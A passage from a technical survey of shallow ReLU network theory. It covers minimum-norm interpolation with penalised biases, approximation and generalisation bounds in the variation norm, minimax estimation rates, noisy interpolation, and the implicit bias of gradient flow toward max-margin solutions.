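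| Function | Value at x = 1.5 | Biases unpenalised | Biases penalised | β = 1/(1 + b²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined dots, kinks at 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.65 | 7 |
| Parabola between 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 3.62 | 6.67 |
| 2[x − 1.5]_+ | 0 | 2 | 3.61 | 6.5 |

The single neuron has the smallest norm because the weight √(1 + x²) is strictly convex. Two kinks of the same sign between neighbouring data points can be merged into one at their weighted average position without changing the function at any data point. Merging them lowers the norm, whereas it would leave the norm unchanged if the biases were unpenalised.

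A duality argument shows that no function through the four points has a smaller norm than 2[x − 1.5]_+. Let g be the continuous function that is zero outside [0, 3], is straight between data points, and on [1, 2] follows the tangent to √(1 + x²) at x = 1.5. Since g never exceeds the weight √(1 + x²), the norm of f is at least ∫ g f″. Integrating by parts twice turns this integral into a weighted sum of the values of f at the data points, so it is the same for every f through the points. For 2[x − 1.5]_+ it is 2g(1.5) = 3.61, so every interpolant has norm at least 3.61. Equality requires all of f″ to be at x = 1.5, the only point where g touches the weight, so the minimiser is unique. With unpenalised biases, the weight is 1 everywhere and g can touch it along the whole interval from 1 to 2, which allows many minimisers.

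Boursier and Flammarion prove that the minimiser is unique for any data with one input variable, provided that the network has a free affine term. They first show that it has at most one kink between neighbouring data points, and so at most N − 1 kinks. The slopes at the two ends of an interval determine the position and size of its kink, so N slopes, one for each data point, describe a candidate. The best slope at each point lies between the slopes of the straight lines to its two neighbours. This lets them compute the minimiser by dynamic programming on a grid of slopes. In one example the minimiser has four kinks, while the function that joins neighbouring data points with straight lines has seven.

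### When the minimiser is not the sparsest function

The minimiser is unique for all data, but its sparsity depends on a condition. Boursier and Flammarion prove that it has the fewest kinks of any interpolant if no six consecutive points form a strictly convex or strictly concave run, where the slopes δ_i keep increasing or keep decreasing. The four points above meet this condition. They do not lie on a line, so any interpolant needs at least one kink, and 2[x − 1.5]_+ has exactly one.

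The conclusion can fail with six points, for example with inputs −5, −4, −3, 3, 4 and 5 and labels 1.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 and 1.5. The function [|x| − 3.5]_+ fits them with two kinks, the fewest possible, and has norm 7.28. Another interpolant has kinks at −4, 0 and 4, where its slope changes from −1 to −½, then to ½ and then to 1. Its norm is 5.12. Both functions have ∫|f″| = 2, but the second has half of its slope change at the origin, where the weight is smallest.

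Boursier and Flammarion report that for random data with long convex runs, such as runs of 35 points, the minimiser is rarely among the sparsest interpolants. Its number of kinks seems able to come arbitrarily close to 34, while 17 are enough to fit the data.

Classification of points on a line needs no such condition. Here f must satisfy y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for labels y_i of 1 or −1, rather than fit the labels exactly. With penalised biases and an unpenalised affine term, every function with the smallest norm among those meeting this requirement also has the fewest kinks.

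Boursier and Flammarion also trained networks of 200 neurons with weight decay on a small data set. When the penalty included the biases, the resulting function had two kinks, the fewest that can fit the data. When the penalty left out the biases, the neurons' kinks were scattered and part of the curve was almost smooth. With small initial weights, both penalties gave sparse functions, which they attribute to the implicit bias of training.

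### Convex reformulations and their size

The fitting problem has an exact convex version with many more unknowns. Pilanci and Ergen (2020) derived one for training sufficiently wide networks with a regulariser. Kumar and Haupt (2020), in *Convexifying Sparse Interpolation with Infinitely Wide Neural Networks*, derived one for exact interpolation by networks of ReLU or leaky ReLU neurons, with or without a constraint on the biases.

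The original problem is not convex because changing w and b changes the data points at which a neuron is active. Kumar and Haupt group neurons by activation pattern, meaning the set of data points where they are active. Within one pattern, a neuron's outputs at the data are linear in w and b, and a neuron has that pattern when w and b satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Each neuron can be scaled so that its output weight is 1 or −1. Two neurons with the same pattern and the same output weight can then be merged by adding their input weights and biases. The merged neuron's output at each data point is the sum of theirs, and the sum of ‖w‖ over all neurons does not rise, because ‖w + w′‖ ≤ ‖w‖ + ‖w′‖. Each pattern therefore needs at most one positive and one negative neuron. The problem is then to minimise the sum of ‖w‖ over these neurons, subject to the inequalities and the condition that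 the network fits the data.

A solver for this problem can find a global minimiser without training a network, but the minimiser need not be unique. Kumar and Haupt used the inputs −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 with labels 1, −1, 1, 1, −1 and 1. The slopes between neighbouring points are −5, 5, 0, −5 and 5. The middle slope lies strictly between its neighbours, so the minimisers can take any value from 1 to 2 at x = 0. Kumar and Haupt found several solutions with different numbers of pieces. When they bounded the length of (w, b) instead of w alone, they found only one. Under that bound, the minimiser is the function that peaks at x = 0, for which the weighted formula gives 33.3, compared with 33.5 for the function that is flat between −0.2 and 0.2.

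The number of unknowns grows with the number of activation patterns, which is at most 2 Σ_{i=1}^d C(N, i), where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N points. For 100 points, the bound is 200 on a line and about 39 trillion in ten dimensions. Kumar and Haupt consider the formulation intractable for even moderate d when there are more data points than dimensions.

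## What a small norm guarantees about approximation and generalisation

A network with few neurons can approximate a function with a small variation norm well, and a moderate amount of data is enough to learn it. Neither the number of neurons nor the amount of data depends much on the number d of input variables. By contrast, as Bach notes, learning an arbitrary Lipschitz function in d ≥ 2 dimensions to within an error ε takes at least on the order of ε^(−d) data points, which is about ten billion for ten input variables and an error of 0.1. Statisticians call this exponential growth with d the curse of dimensionality.

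### A network built from random neurons

Suppose a measure of total mass V represents a function f. Draw n neurons independently at random, with probabilities proportional to the absolute mass the measure gives them. Give each neuron the output weight V/n, or −V/n where the measure is negative, and call the resulting network f_n. At every input x, the average of f_n(x) over all draws is f(x). Because the neurons are independent, their variances add, so the variance of f_n(x) is at most V²K²/n, where K is the largest absolute output of any neuron on the domain. Some draw does at least as well as the average, so there is a network of n neurons with root-mean-square error at most VK/√n.

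The dimension d does not appear in this bound. For inputs in the unit ball, weights of length 1 and biases between −1 and 1, K is 2 for every d. Bernard Maurey found the argument, and Andrew Barron first applied it to neural networks in 1993. Siegel and Xu (2021), in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths*, prove a more general version that also covers errors measured by the average p-th power, for any finite p ≥ 2.

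Siegel and Xu also give a converse, which follows from their definition of the norm. If networks approximate a function of infinite norm ever more closely, the sum of their absolute output weights must grow without limit.

Drawing neurons at random uses more of them than necessary. For example, on [0, 1], f(x) = x²/2 equals the integral of [x − t]_+ over t from 0 to 1, so a measure of mass 1 represents it. If we draw n kinks at random and give each neuron weight 1/n, the root-mean-square error is 0.18/√n, or 0.018 for n = 100. If we instead put one kink in the middle of each of n equal cells, the error is at most 1/(8n²), or 0.0000125 for n = 100. An active neuron's output x − t is linear in t, so replacing all the neurons in a cell with one in the middle changes the network's output only at inputs inside that cell.

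### The best possible exponent

The same idea works in higher dimensions. A neuron with an input weight vector of length 1 has d free parameters, d − 1 for its direction and one for its bias. One can divide the set of parameters into n cells, each about n^(−1/d) wide. The neurons within a cell are similar, so one can interpolate between a few of them and use random sampling only for the remainder.

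The size of the remainder depends on how smoothly a neuron changes with its parameters. The derivative of a ReLU neuron with respect to its bias is a step function. Moving a step by a distance δ changes its value only on a strip of width δ, which gives a root-mean-square change of about √δ. A ReLU neuron therefore has one and a half derivatives in its parameters, and the remainder is of order n^(−3/(2d)). Sampling reduces it by a further factor of √n, so the error is of order

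V n^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)).

Bach had already obtained this rate for ReLU networks, measuring error by its largest value on the domain, from a geometric theorem about approximating convex bodies by sums of line segments. The smoothness argument of Siegel and Xu extends the rate to the powers [t]_+^m, for which 3/(2d) becomes (2m + 1)/(2d). They also prove that no better exponent is possible for networks with bounded output weights. *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Approximation Rate of Shallow Neural Networks* (2021) shows that this remains true if one bounds only the largest output weight and not the sum of the weights.

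The exponent is −2 with one input, as in the example, and −0.65 with ten, and it approaches −0.5 as d grows. Halving the error takes 1.4 times as many neurons for d = 1, 2.9 times as many for d = 10, and at most four times as many for any d.

These rates require neurons chosen to suit the target function f. Suppose we instead fix n functions before seeing f and adjust only their coefficients, as in a network with frozen random neurons. Siegel and Xu prove that the worst error over the norm ball then falls no faster than n^(−3/(2d)), whichever n functions we fix. For d = 10 the exponent is −0.15, so at this rate halving the error takes about 100 times as many functions.

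### Why the width does not enter the generalisation bound

Bach uses the Rademacher complexity to bound the gap between training and test error over all functions of norm at most V. This complexity measures how well a set of functions can fit random noise. Each of the N data points x_i gets a random sign τ_i = ±1, and the complexity is the largest value of |(1/N) Σ τ_i f(x_i)| over functions f in the set, averaged over the random signs.

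Every function f in the norm ball of radius V is a weighted average of neurons with output weight V or −V, or a limit of such averages. The correlation with the random signs is linear in f, so it cannot exceed that of the best such neuron. The complexity of the ball is therefore V times that of the set of single neurons, and it does not depend on the width of the network.

The remaining step is to bound the correlation of one neuron with random signs τ_i. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so a standard lemma lets us remove the ReLU if we allow for a constant factor. This leaves a linear function of the extended inputs z_i = (x_i, R), where R is the largest length of any input and the extra entry accounts for the bias. The linear function most correlated with the signs points in the direction of Σ τ_i z_i. Because the signs are independent, the cross terms in the squared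 length of this sum average to zero, so its average length is at most √(Σ‖z_i‖²) ≤ R√(2N). Dividing by N and multiplying by V gives a complexity of order VR/√N.

Bach scales the neurons so that R disappears. The expected largest gap between training and test error is then at most 4GV/√N, where G is the steepest slope of the loss. For the logistic loss, G is 1, so a norm of V = 10 gives a bound of 0.4 with N = 10,000 data points and 0.04 with a million. A network that always outputs zero has a logistic loss of 0.69, so a bound of 0.4 is barely informative.

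The calculation also shows how large the norm must be to fit noise. A function that equals the random sign at every data point has correlation 1 with the signs, so its norm must on average be at least of order √N. At that norm the bound no longer shrinks as N grows. In the two CIFAR-10 runs described at the start, one architecture fitted both correct and random labels. The two trained networks had the same number of weights but could have had different norms, so a norm could distinguish them.

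The radius R can depend on the input dimension d. If we know only that each coordinate of x is at most r in absolute value, R can be as large as r√d. Bach shows that measuring input weights by ‖w‖₁ replaces the factor √d with √(2 log(d + 1)). With 10,000 input variables, this reduces the factor from 100 to about 4.3. A neuron that uses many variables has a larger norm under ‖w‖₁, so the change helps only for targets that depend on few variables.

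### Targets that depend on few directions

Bach writes F1 for the space with the variation norm and F2 for the RKHS obtained from a fixed distribution τ over neurons. A single neuron belongs to F1 but generally not to F2.

Consider a measure of mass 1 concentrated on neurons that point in nearly the same direction. If these neurons have probability ε under τ, the measure's density with respect to τ must average 1/ε on them. Its L1 norm is still 1, but its L2 norm is at least 1/√ε. In ten dimensions, only about 0.03 percent of all directions lie within 30 degrees of a given one, so if τ is uniform over directions, concentrating the measure there gives an L2 norm of at least 59. The L2 norm grows without limit as the measure concentrates further.

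This matters for a target such as g(w·x), which varies in only one direction. Its F1 norm does not depend on d and is finite if g has two bounded derivatives. Bach's general condition for membership in F2 requires about d/2 bounded derivatives, or seven for ReLU networks with d = 10. He also constructs functions of a single direction that have about d/2 derivatives but lie outside F2, so depending on one direction does not relax this requirement.

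Bach uses these facts to bound the excess risk, which is the expected test loss minus that of the target. The bounds in the table leave out logarithmic factors and apply to ReLU neurons and inputs with bounded coordinates.

| Target | Bound for F1 | Bound for F2 |
|---|---|---|
| Affine function | d^(1/2) N^(−1/2) | d N^(−1/2) |
| Network with k neurons | k d^(1/2) N^(−1/2) | N^(−1/(d+3)) |
| Sum of k Lipschitz functions of one direction each | k d^(1/2) N^(−1/4) | N^(−1/(d+3)) |
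| Lipschitz function of s unknown directions | d^(1/2) N^(−1/(s+3)) | N^(−1/(d+3)) |
| Any Lipschitz function | N^(−1/(d+3)) | N^(−1/(d+3)) |

For a target that depends on two of 100 directions, a thousand times as much data lowers the F1 bound by a factor of 4 and the F2 bound by 7 percent. The learner does not need to be given the two directions, or even their number. If the target has no such structure, F1 has no advantage. The entries for F2 are upper bounds, so they do not by themselves prove that kernel methods do badly.

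### The best rates for noisy data

*Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* by Parhi and Nowak proves the missing lower bound. The data are N inputs in the unit ball with labels y = f(x) + Gaussian noise of variance σ². The target f has Radon seminorm at most C, and the seminorm does not penalise affine functions. The estimator is the least-squares fit among all functions with seminorm at most C. A wide enough network with a skip connection computes such a fit if training with weight decay reaches a global minimum and λ is set correctly, which depends on C and the data.

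The mean squared error of this estimator is at most of order

C^(2d/(2d+3)) (σ²/N)^((d+3)/(2d+3)),

up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on d. Parhi and Nowak prove that no method has a better worst-case rate over the same set of targets, so the rate N^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)) is minimax optimal up to logarithms. *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLU^k neural networks* (2023) confirms the exponent for the integral space without free affine functions.

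The exponent comes from counting how many functions it takes to approximate every member of the norm ball to within ε. The logarithm of that number is of order ε^(−2d/(d+3)). With N noisy labels, one can pick out one of these functions when Nε² is comparable to this logarithm. Setting the two equal gives ε² of order N^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)).

In a linear method, such as a smoothing spline or a kernel method with a squared penalty, the fitted function depends linearly on the labels. Parhi and Nowak prove that the worst-case error of linear methods over the ball falls no faster than N^(−3/(d+3)). With ten inputs, the optimal rate is N^(−13/23), or about N^(−0.57), while the best possible rate for a linear method is N^(−3/13), or about N^(−0.23). Reducing the error tenfold then takes about 59 times as much data at the optimal rate and at least 21,500 times as much with a linear method.

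| Inputs d | Optimal rate | Limit for linear methods | Extra data for a tenfold smaller error, optimal | The same, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N^(−4/5) | N^(−3/4) | 18 times | 22 times |
| 3 | N^(−2/3) | N^(−1/2) | 32 times | 100 times |
| 10 | N^(−13/23) | N^(−3/13) | 59 times | 21,500 times |
| 100 | N^(−103/203) | N^(−3/103) | 94 times | 2 × 10^34 times |

With one input, the gap is small, and older methods such as splines whose kinks adapt to the data also reach the optimal rate. The large gap in high dimensions comes from targets that are rough in a few directions. The norm ball also contains smooth functions with d + 1 square-integrable derivatives, which are easier to learn, with a minimax rate of N^(−11/16) (about N^(−0.69)) for d = 10.

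Parhi and Nowak illustrate the gap with two target functions of two variables. Both a shallow network with weight decay and a thin-plate spline, which is a kernel method, recovered a sum of three Gaussian bumps well. For a triangular wave that varies in one random direction, the network did well and the spline did badly. They tuned λ by hand for each method and compared the results by eye, so the pictures show the mechanism but not the size of the gap.

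They conclude that kernel approximations of neural networks fail to capture how networks behave in practice. The theorem alone does not establish this, because it concerns global minima and the worst targets in the ball. Training can also limit a network to the slower rates of kernel methods. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, prove that wide deep ReLU networks trained in the lazy regime match the optimal rates of kernel methods for targets suited to the kernel. To the extent that such a network behaves as a kernel method, the limit on linear methods over the variation-norm ball also applies to it, however deep it is.

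### Targets with a large or infinite norm

All these guarantees weaken as the norm of the target grows, and many simple targets, such as the pyramid in the earlier section, have infinite norm. One can still learn such a target by fitting a nearby function of finite norm and letting the norm grow with the amount of data.

Bach works out this trade-off for Lipschitz functions of s directions. The best approximation by a function of norm at most V has an error of order V^(−2/(s+1)), up to a logarithmic factor. Learning within this ball adds an error of order V/√N. The two errors are of the same order when V is of order N^((s+1)/(2(s+3))), which gives a total error of order N^(−1/(s+3)), as in the table. For the pyramid, s is 2, so a uniform error of 0.01 requires a norm of order 1,000.

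Smoother targets allow faster rates. *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLU^k neural networks* proves that least squares with shallow ReLU networks reaches the rate N^(−2α/(2α+d)) for targets with smoothness α (roughly, α bounded derivatives) if α < (d + 3)/2. No method can reach a faster rate for such targets.

Li, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Shallow ReLU^s Networks in L^p-Type and Sobolev Spaces*, prove a similar result for networks trained with a penalty on the path norm, where the size of a neuron's input weights and bias is ‖w‖₁ + |b|. Earlier results for this penalty gave a rate of N^(−(d+2)/(2d+2)) over the Barron space. Earlier results with the optimal rate used Euclidean lengths and assumed bounded or Gaussian noise. They obtain the optimal rate up to a logarithm, for any noise with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Their theorem requires a width of order N^(d/(2d+3)), or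 about 400 neurons, up to a constant, for ten inputs and a million data points.

Their result for smooth targets again has a threshold at α = (d + 3)/2 for ReLU networks. Below it, for whole numbers α, the path-norm penalty gives the optimal rate N^(−2α/(2α+d)), up to a logarithm, even though these targets need not have finite norm. Above it, the guaranteed rate stops improving, because the proof uses only the fact that the target lies in the Barron space. For d = 10 the threshold is 6.5, so for a target with ten derivatives the guarantee stays at N^(−0.57), while the optimal rate is N^(−0.67). For targets with only one derivative, the optimal rate is N^(−1/6), and no method can improve on it over the whole set of such targets.

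Li and colleagues also study spaces between F2 and F1. These contain the functions whose density p over a fixed distribution of neurons has a finite integral of |p|^q, with q between 1 and 2. For q = 1.5, ten inputs and evenly spread neurons, they prove an approximation error of order n^(−0.48) with n neurons, compared with a known bound of about n^(−0.33) for frozen random neurons. However, if |p|^1.5 has a finite integral, so does |p|, so every function in these spaces is also in F1, and its F1 norm is no larger than its norm in the intermediate space. The faster F1 rate of n^(−0.65) therefore applies to all of them. Li and colleagues list matching lower bounds for the intermediate spaces as an open problem, along with distributions of neurons that are not uniform.

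### Constants that grow with the dimension

The exponents in the sharp rates barely depend on d, but the constants may depend on it strongly. Siegel and Xu warn that the constants in their upper bounds may be quite large and do not estimate them. The constant in Parhi and Nowak's estimation rate also depends on d, in a way they do not specify. A constant that grew exponentially with d would bring back the curse of dimensionality.

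The simpler bounds have known constants. In Maurey's argument the constant is the largest output of a neuron, and in the Rademacher bound it is a fixed number times the length of the inputs. Both bounds have an exponent of one half, which is close to the sharp exponents when d is large, so they lose little. For d = 10, they give n^(−0.5) with a known constant, compared with n^(−0.65) with an unknown one.

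The norm of the target can grow with the dimension d. For the smooth bumps of the earlier section it grows only like d², so bounds proportional to the norm remain usable. For a family of targets whose norm grows exponentially with d, these bounds also grow exponentially, even if their other factors don't depend on d.

### The difficulty of finding the minimiser

The estimation theorem assumes a global minimum. The conditional gradient method can search for it directly, building the network one neuron at a time. At each step, it looks for the neuron whose outputs correlate best with the current errors, then mixes it into the network. For a smooth convex loss, Bach shows that the excess loss after t steps is at most of order V²/t. The method also explicitly constructs a network with the error that Maurey's argument guarantees.

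Each step is computationally hard. For the threshold activation, finding the best neuron amounts to finding the half-space that misclassifies the fewest points. It is NP-hard to distinguish data for which some half-space misclassifies 1 percent of the points from data for which every half-space misclassifies at least 49 percent, so no known algorithm does this in polynomial time on all inputs. The ReLU problem is NP-hard too, and so is finding a neuron whose correlation is within a constant factor of the best. Bach tried to relax the problem to a convex one but found no polynomial-time algorithm that kept the good dependence on dimension, and he left open whether one exists.

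These hardness results are for worst-case data in a dimension that can grow. For a fixed d, an algorithm can enumerate all the activation patterns in polynomial time, but there are so many, by the count given earlier, that this is practical only for a few inputs.

An approximate search is also useful. If every step finds a neuron whose correlation is within a factor κ of the best, a modified version of the method finds a function of norm at most V whose loss is no worse than that of any function of norm V/κ.

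The generalisation bound holds for every function in the norm ball at once, so it covers any network with small path norm, even if the network is not a minimiser and whatever algorithm produced it. If such a network has low training loss, its test loss is low too. NP-hardness therefore limits what one can guarantee before training, but one can still check the norm and the training loss afterwards to apply the bound.

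### Fitting noisy labels exactly

Weight decay with a positive λ does not fit the labels exactly. As λ goes to zero, the fitted function approaches a minimum-norm interpolant, whose norm is large if the labels are noisy. With one input and N evenly spaced points on [0, 1], independent noise of standard deviation σ makes the slope change by about 2σN on average from one interval to the next, so ∫|f″| is about 2σN², or roughly 2,000 for σ = 0.1 and N = 100. The bound V/√N then grows with N, so it gives no guarantee.

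The interpolant may still predict tolerably well. If it joins the data points with straight lines, the error due to noise between two neighbouring points is a weighted average of the noise at both. The square of this error, averaged over the noise and the interval, is 2σ²/3. As N grows, the mean squared distance from a Lipschitz target tends to this value, so the error does not vanish with more data but stays below the noise variance σ². Overfitting is called tempered when the error levels off above the best possible value, as here, and catastrophic when it grows without limit.

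*Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* by Joshi, Vardi and Srebro proves that for random inputs on an interval, minimum-norm interpolation is tempered in absolute error and catastrophic in squared error. It differs from connecting neighbouring data points with straight lines where the minimiser has a single kink between two data points, as it did when a penalty on the biases broke the tie between minimisers.

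The interpolant of smallest norm can leave the range of the labels. The lines joining the points (−0.1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1.1, 1) have slopes −10, 0 and 10, and all the labels lie between 0 and 1. If weight decay includes the biases and the affine part is free, the function that follows these lines, and so is zero between x = 0 and x = 1, has norm 24.1. The unique interpolant of smallest norm instead continues the first line down to −5 at x = 0.5 and then rises along the last line, with norm 22.4.

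With random inputs and noisy labels, such spikes occur wherever a gap of ordinary length lies between two very short ones. If both short gaps are a fraction s of the ordinary length, the slopes across them and the depth of the spike are of order σ/s in the same units. The chance that both gaps are this short is of order s², so spikes twice as deep are four times rarer.

A rough count explains the theorem. Spikes that are twice as deep and four times as rare contribute half as much to the absolute error, so its total stays bounded. They contribute the same amount to the squared error, because the square is four times as large. As N grows, deeper spikes appear, and their total contribution to the squared error grows roughly in proportion to log N.

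Even the absolute error is infinite when averaged over all possible training sets. The last two inputs can lie arbitrarily close together, and the minimiser continues the line through them to the end of the interval. Such training sets are rare, but the slopes they produce are steep enough to make the average diverge.

The estimator in Parhi and Nowak's theorem avoids these problems by keeping its norm no larger than the target's. It cannot fit the noise closely, because that would require a norm of order σN², and its mean squared error tends to zero as the amount of data grows.

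## What is proved about gradient training with very small steps

The theorems so far describe functions that minimise a penalised loss. When people train a network without a penalty, the choice among the many solutions that fit the data depends on the algorithm. Gradient flow is the easiest algorithm to analyse. The weights θ move continuously downhill on the training loss L,

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ),

which leaves out any effect of the step size. The question is whether the function at the end of this path has the smallest variation norm among those that fit.

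### Linear classifiers

For a linear classifier w·x and labels y_i = ±1, the answer is known. The margin of w is the smallest value of y_i w·x_i/‖w‖, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest data point if w classifies every point correctly. Suppose that some w does so. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), is positive at every finite w but tends to zero as w grows in a separating direction, so training never finishes. As Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, from any starting point and with any small enough fixed step size,

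w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector with y_i ŵ·x_i ≥ 1 for every i. The remainder ρ(t) grows at most like log log t, so the direction of w converges to that of ŵ, which has the largest margin.

This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. Each data point contributes to the gradient in proportion to about exp(−y_i w·x_i). If two points have margins 1 and 1.5 and w has length 10, the point with the smaller margin contributes e⁵ ≈ 148 times as much as the other. As w grows, the points with the smallest margin dominate the gradient, and w becomes a combination of these points with nonnegative coefficients, which is the optimality condition for ŵ. The starting point does not affect the limiting direction because the length of w tends to infinity.

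The loss falls like 1/t, but the distance between the directions of w and ŵ falls only like 1/log t, so halving that distance can require squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The norm also depends on the algorithm, and changing one weight at a time leads to the largest ℓ1 margin instead. If the classifier has an intercept b, gradient descent minimises ‖w‖² + b², whereas the standard support vector machine leaves b out. Boursier and Flammarion made the same point about the biases of shallow networks.

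### From linear classifiers to networks

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by c > 0 multiplies its output by a fixed power of c. For a shallow ReLU network the power is 2, with each bias treated as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. The natural counterpart of the problem that defines ŵ is to minimise ½‖θ‖² over all weights θ subject to y_i f_θ(x_i) ≥ 1 for every i. If the network is wide enough and the variation norm includes the biases, the rescaling argument for weight decay shows that a solution computes a function of smallest variation norm among those that meet the constraints.

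Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, and Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, proved a theorem for homogeneous networks of any depth, restated in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021). If the average logistic loss over n data points ever falls below (ln 2)/n, the network classifies every point correctly. Gradient flow then drives the loss to zero and the weights to infinity, and the direction of θ converges to a stationary point of the minimisation problem. At a stationary point, θ is a nonnegative combination of the gradients of y_i f_θ(x_i) at the data points where the constraint holds with equality.

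For a linear classifier, the problem is convex, so a stationary point is optimal, but for a network a stationary point need not be optimal. For example, let x₁ and x₂ be perpendicular inputs of length 1, both with label +1. A single neuron pointing along x₁ + x₂ gives both points the value 1 with ½‖θ‖² = √2. Two neurons, one along x₁ and the other along x₂, also give both points the value 1 and form a stationary point, but with ½‖θ‖² = 2.

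Gradient flow can end at the worse solution. This happens when both neurons start with positive output weights, the first active only at x₁ and the second only at x₂. Since the ReLU is flat for negative inputs, x₂ does not affect the first neuron's gradient. The gradient from x₁ moves that neuron's input weights only in a direction perpendicular to x₂, so the neuron stays inactive at x₂. Likewise, the second neuron stays inactive at x₁, so each neuron fits only the point where it started active.

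In the example, gradient flow balances the two layers as weight decay does, but it does not merge neurons, which may also be necessary to reach the variation norm. For a neuron v[w·x]_+, the flow equations have the form dv/dt = D·w and dw/dt = vD, where D is the combined contribution of the data points at which the neuron is active. Both v² and ‖w‖² therefore change at the rate 2vD·w, so their difference stays constant. If the weights start near zero, |v| stays close to ‖w‖, and ½(v² + ‖w‖²) stays close to the path norm |v|‖w‖.

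### Infinitely wide networks

The flow in this example goes wrong because no neuron starts out active at both points. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) removes this obstacle by using infinitely many neurons that start in all directions. A neuron has output φ(u, x), where u is the vector of all its weights, and φ(ru, x) = r²φ(u, x) for r > 0. The network is f(x) = ∫ φ(u, x) dμ(u), where μ is a probability distribution over neurons, and training moves μ. Chizat and Bach prove that, on any bounded time interval, the training path of a finite network converges to that of the infinite one as the width grows.

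To track the directions of the neurons, give each direction the average of ‖u‖² over the neurons pointing that way, then rescale the total to 1. Call the resulting distribution ν_t. If ν_t converges, its limit gives a function that solves

maximise min_i y_i f(x_i) over all f with variation norm at most 1.

Up to a factor of 2, this is the variation norm of the earlier sections, with the biases included. The limit is a global maximiser, although the training problem is not convex.

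The proof combines two kinds of selection, one among neurons and one among data points. Let p_i be the share of point i in the gradient, which for the exponential loss is proportional to exp(−y_i f(x_i)), and let

g(u) = Σ_i p_i y_i φ(u, x_i).

After a change of time scale that leaves the path unaltered, each neuron follows gradient ascent on g. Because φ grows with the square of u, ‖u‖² grows at the rate 4g(u/‖u‖)‖u‖². This growth is exponential, with an exponent that depends on the neuron's direction, so if the shares p_i converge, the directions with the largest g eventually hold all the mass. In the example with two perpendicular points, p is (½, ½) by symmetry. The largest g is 0.25 among neurons along x₁ and 0.354 among those along x₁ + x₂. By time 20, the ratio of the mass along x₁ + x₂ to the mass along x₁ has grown by a factor of about 4,000.

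The shares p_i concentrate on the points with the smallest margin, as in the linear case. For any f of norm at most 1, the smallest margin is at most the weighted average Σ p_i y_i f(x_i), which is at most the maximum of g over the unit sphere. Both bounds are equalities for the limit function, the first because in the limit p_i is nonzero only at the points with the smallest margin, and the second because all the function's neurons maximise g. So no function of norm at most 1 has a larger margin.

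The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The loss has an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does.
- The network can fit arbitrary labels on the training inputs.
- The output φ is a differentiable function of the weights with a Lipschitz gradient. This excludes the ReLU but allows its square.
- The initial neurons cover every direction, as Gaussian weights do. If they all start with identical weights, they stay identical forever.
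- Both ν_t and the gradient with respect to the outputs converge. Chizat and Bach assume this, and whether it always happens is an open question.

For ReLU neurons they prove a partial version, with a continuous distribution of inputs instead of a finite data set. It also assumes that g converges, together with its derivatives, to a sufficiently regular limit, a condition they call arguably too strong. Neither version gives the number of neurons or the amount of time the flow needs. According to Lyu and colleagues, Ji and Telgarsky extended the result to finite networks, but with a width exponential in the input dimension.

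Training fewer of the weights changes the norm:

| What training changes | Norm in which the margin becomes largest | Proved rate after t steps |
|---|---|---|
| Output weights only, with random hidden weights | RKHS norm | 1/√t |
| The overall scale of each neuron, with fixed directions | Variation norm over the available neurons | (log t)/√t |
| All weights, at infinite width | Variation norm | None |

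When only the output weights are trained, each one grows in proportion to its neuron's usefulness, and the mass stays spread over many neurons. When training changes the scale r of a neuron whose output is proportional to r², growth is also proportional to the neuron's current size, so the most useful neurons end up with most of the mass. Fixed directions suffice to reach the variation norm only if they cover the sphere finely, which can take a number of neurons exponential in the dimension. As in the earlier comparison of F1 and F2, the difference in norm affects prediction when the classes differ along only a few directions.

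### Three added points

Lyu and colleagues studied finite-width networks with leaky ReLU neurons, starting from very small weights. They first assume that the data are linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that if x is in the training set, so is −x with the opposite label. The classifier of largest margin is then linear, and gradient flow reaches it for any width m ≥ 2 with probability at least 1 − 2^{−(m−1)}, which is 99.8 percent for ten neurons. Gradient flow can fail to reach it if the relevant initial signs of all the neurons agree, because the solution needs both a positive and a negative output weight.

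Early in training, while the network's outputs are close to zero, each neuron's weights follow the gradient of G(w) = Σ y_i σ(w·x_i), up to a constant factor. A symmetric pair of points contributes y_i(σ(z) − σ(−z)) to G, where z = w·x_i. This is proportional to z, so G is linear and every neuron's weights turn towards one direction or its opposite. The network then behaves like one with two neurons.

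The result can fail when a few points are added to the data. Let w* be the unit vector of the best linear classifier for some separable data, and let u be a unit vector perpendicular to it. Lyu and colleagues add three points, all with label +1: Hw*, εw* + Ku and εw* − Ku, with H and K large and ε small. From small enough initial weights, gradient flow converges to a single leaky ReLU neuron along w*, whose decision boundary is linear. Its margin is not the largest possible, because it gives the last two points scores proportional to ε, and a network that also had neurons along u and −u could achieve a much larger margin.

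The point Hw* is so far out that it dominates G, so every neuron with a positive output weight turns towards w* while it is still tiny. The neuron is then active at both εw* + Ku and εw* − Ku, whose pulls along u and −u cancel, so the neurons don't split into the two groups that a larger margin requires. Neurons with negative output weights turn towards −w*, where the small slope of the leaky ReLU makes them grow more slowly, so their share of the network vanishes.

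This does not contradict the theorem of Chizat and Bach, even apart from their smoothness assumption, because the two results take limits in different orders. Lyu and colleagues fix the width and then make the initial weights so small that the neurons finish turning before any of them grows. Chizat and Bach fix the initial distribution and let the width grow, so at any finite time some neurons still point near u and −u.

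### Square loss and orthogonal inputs

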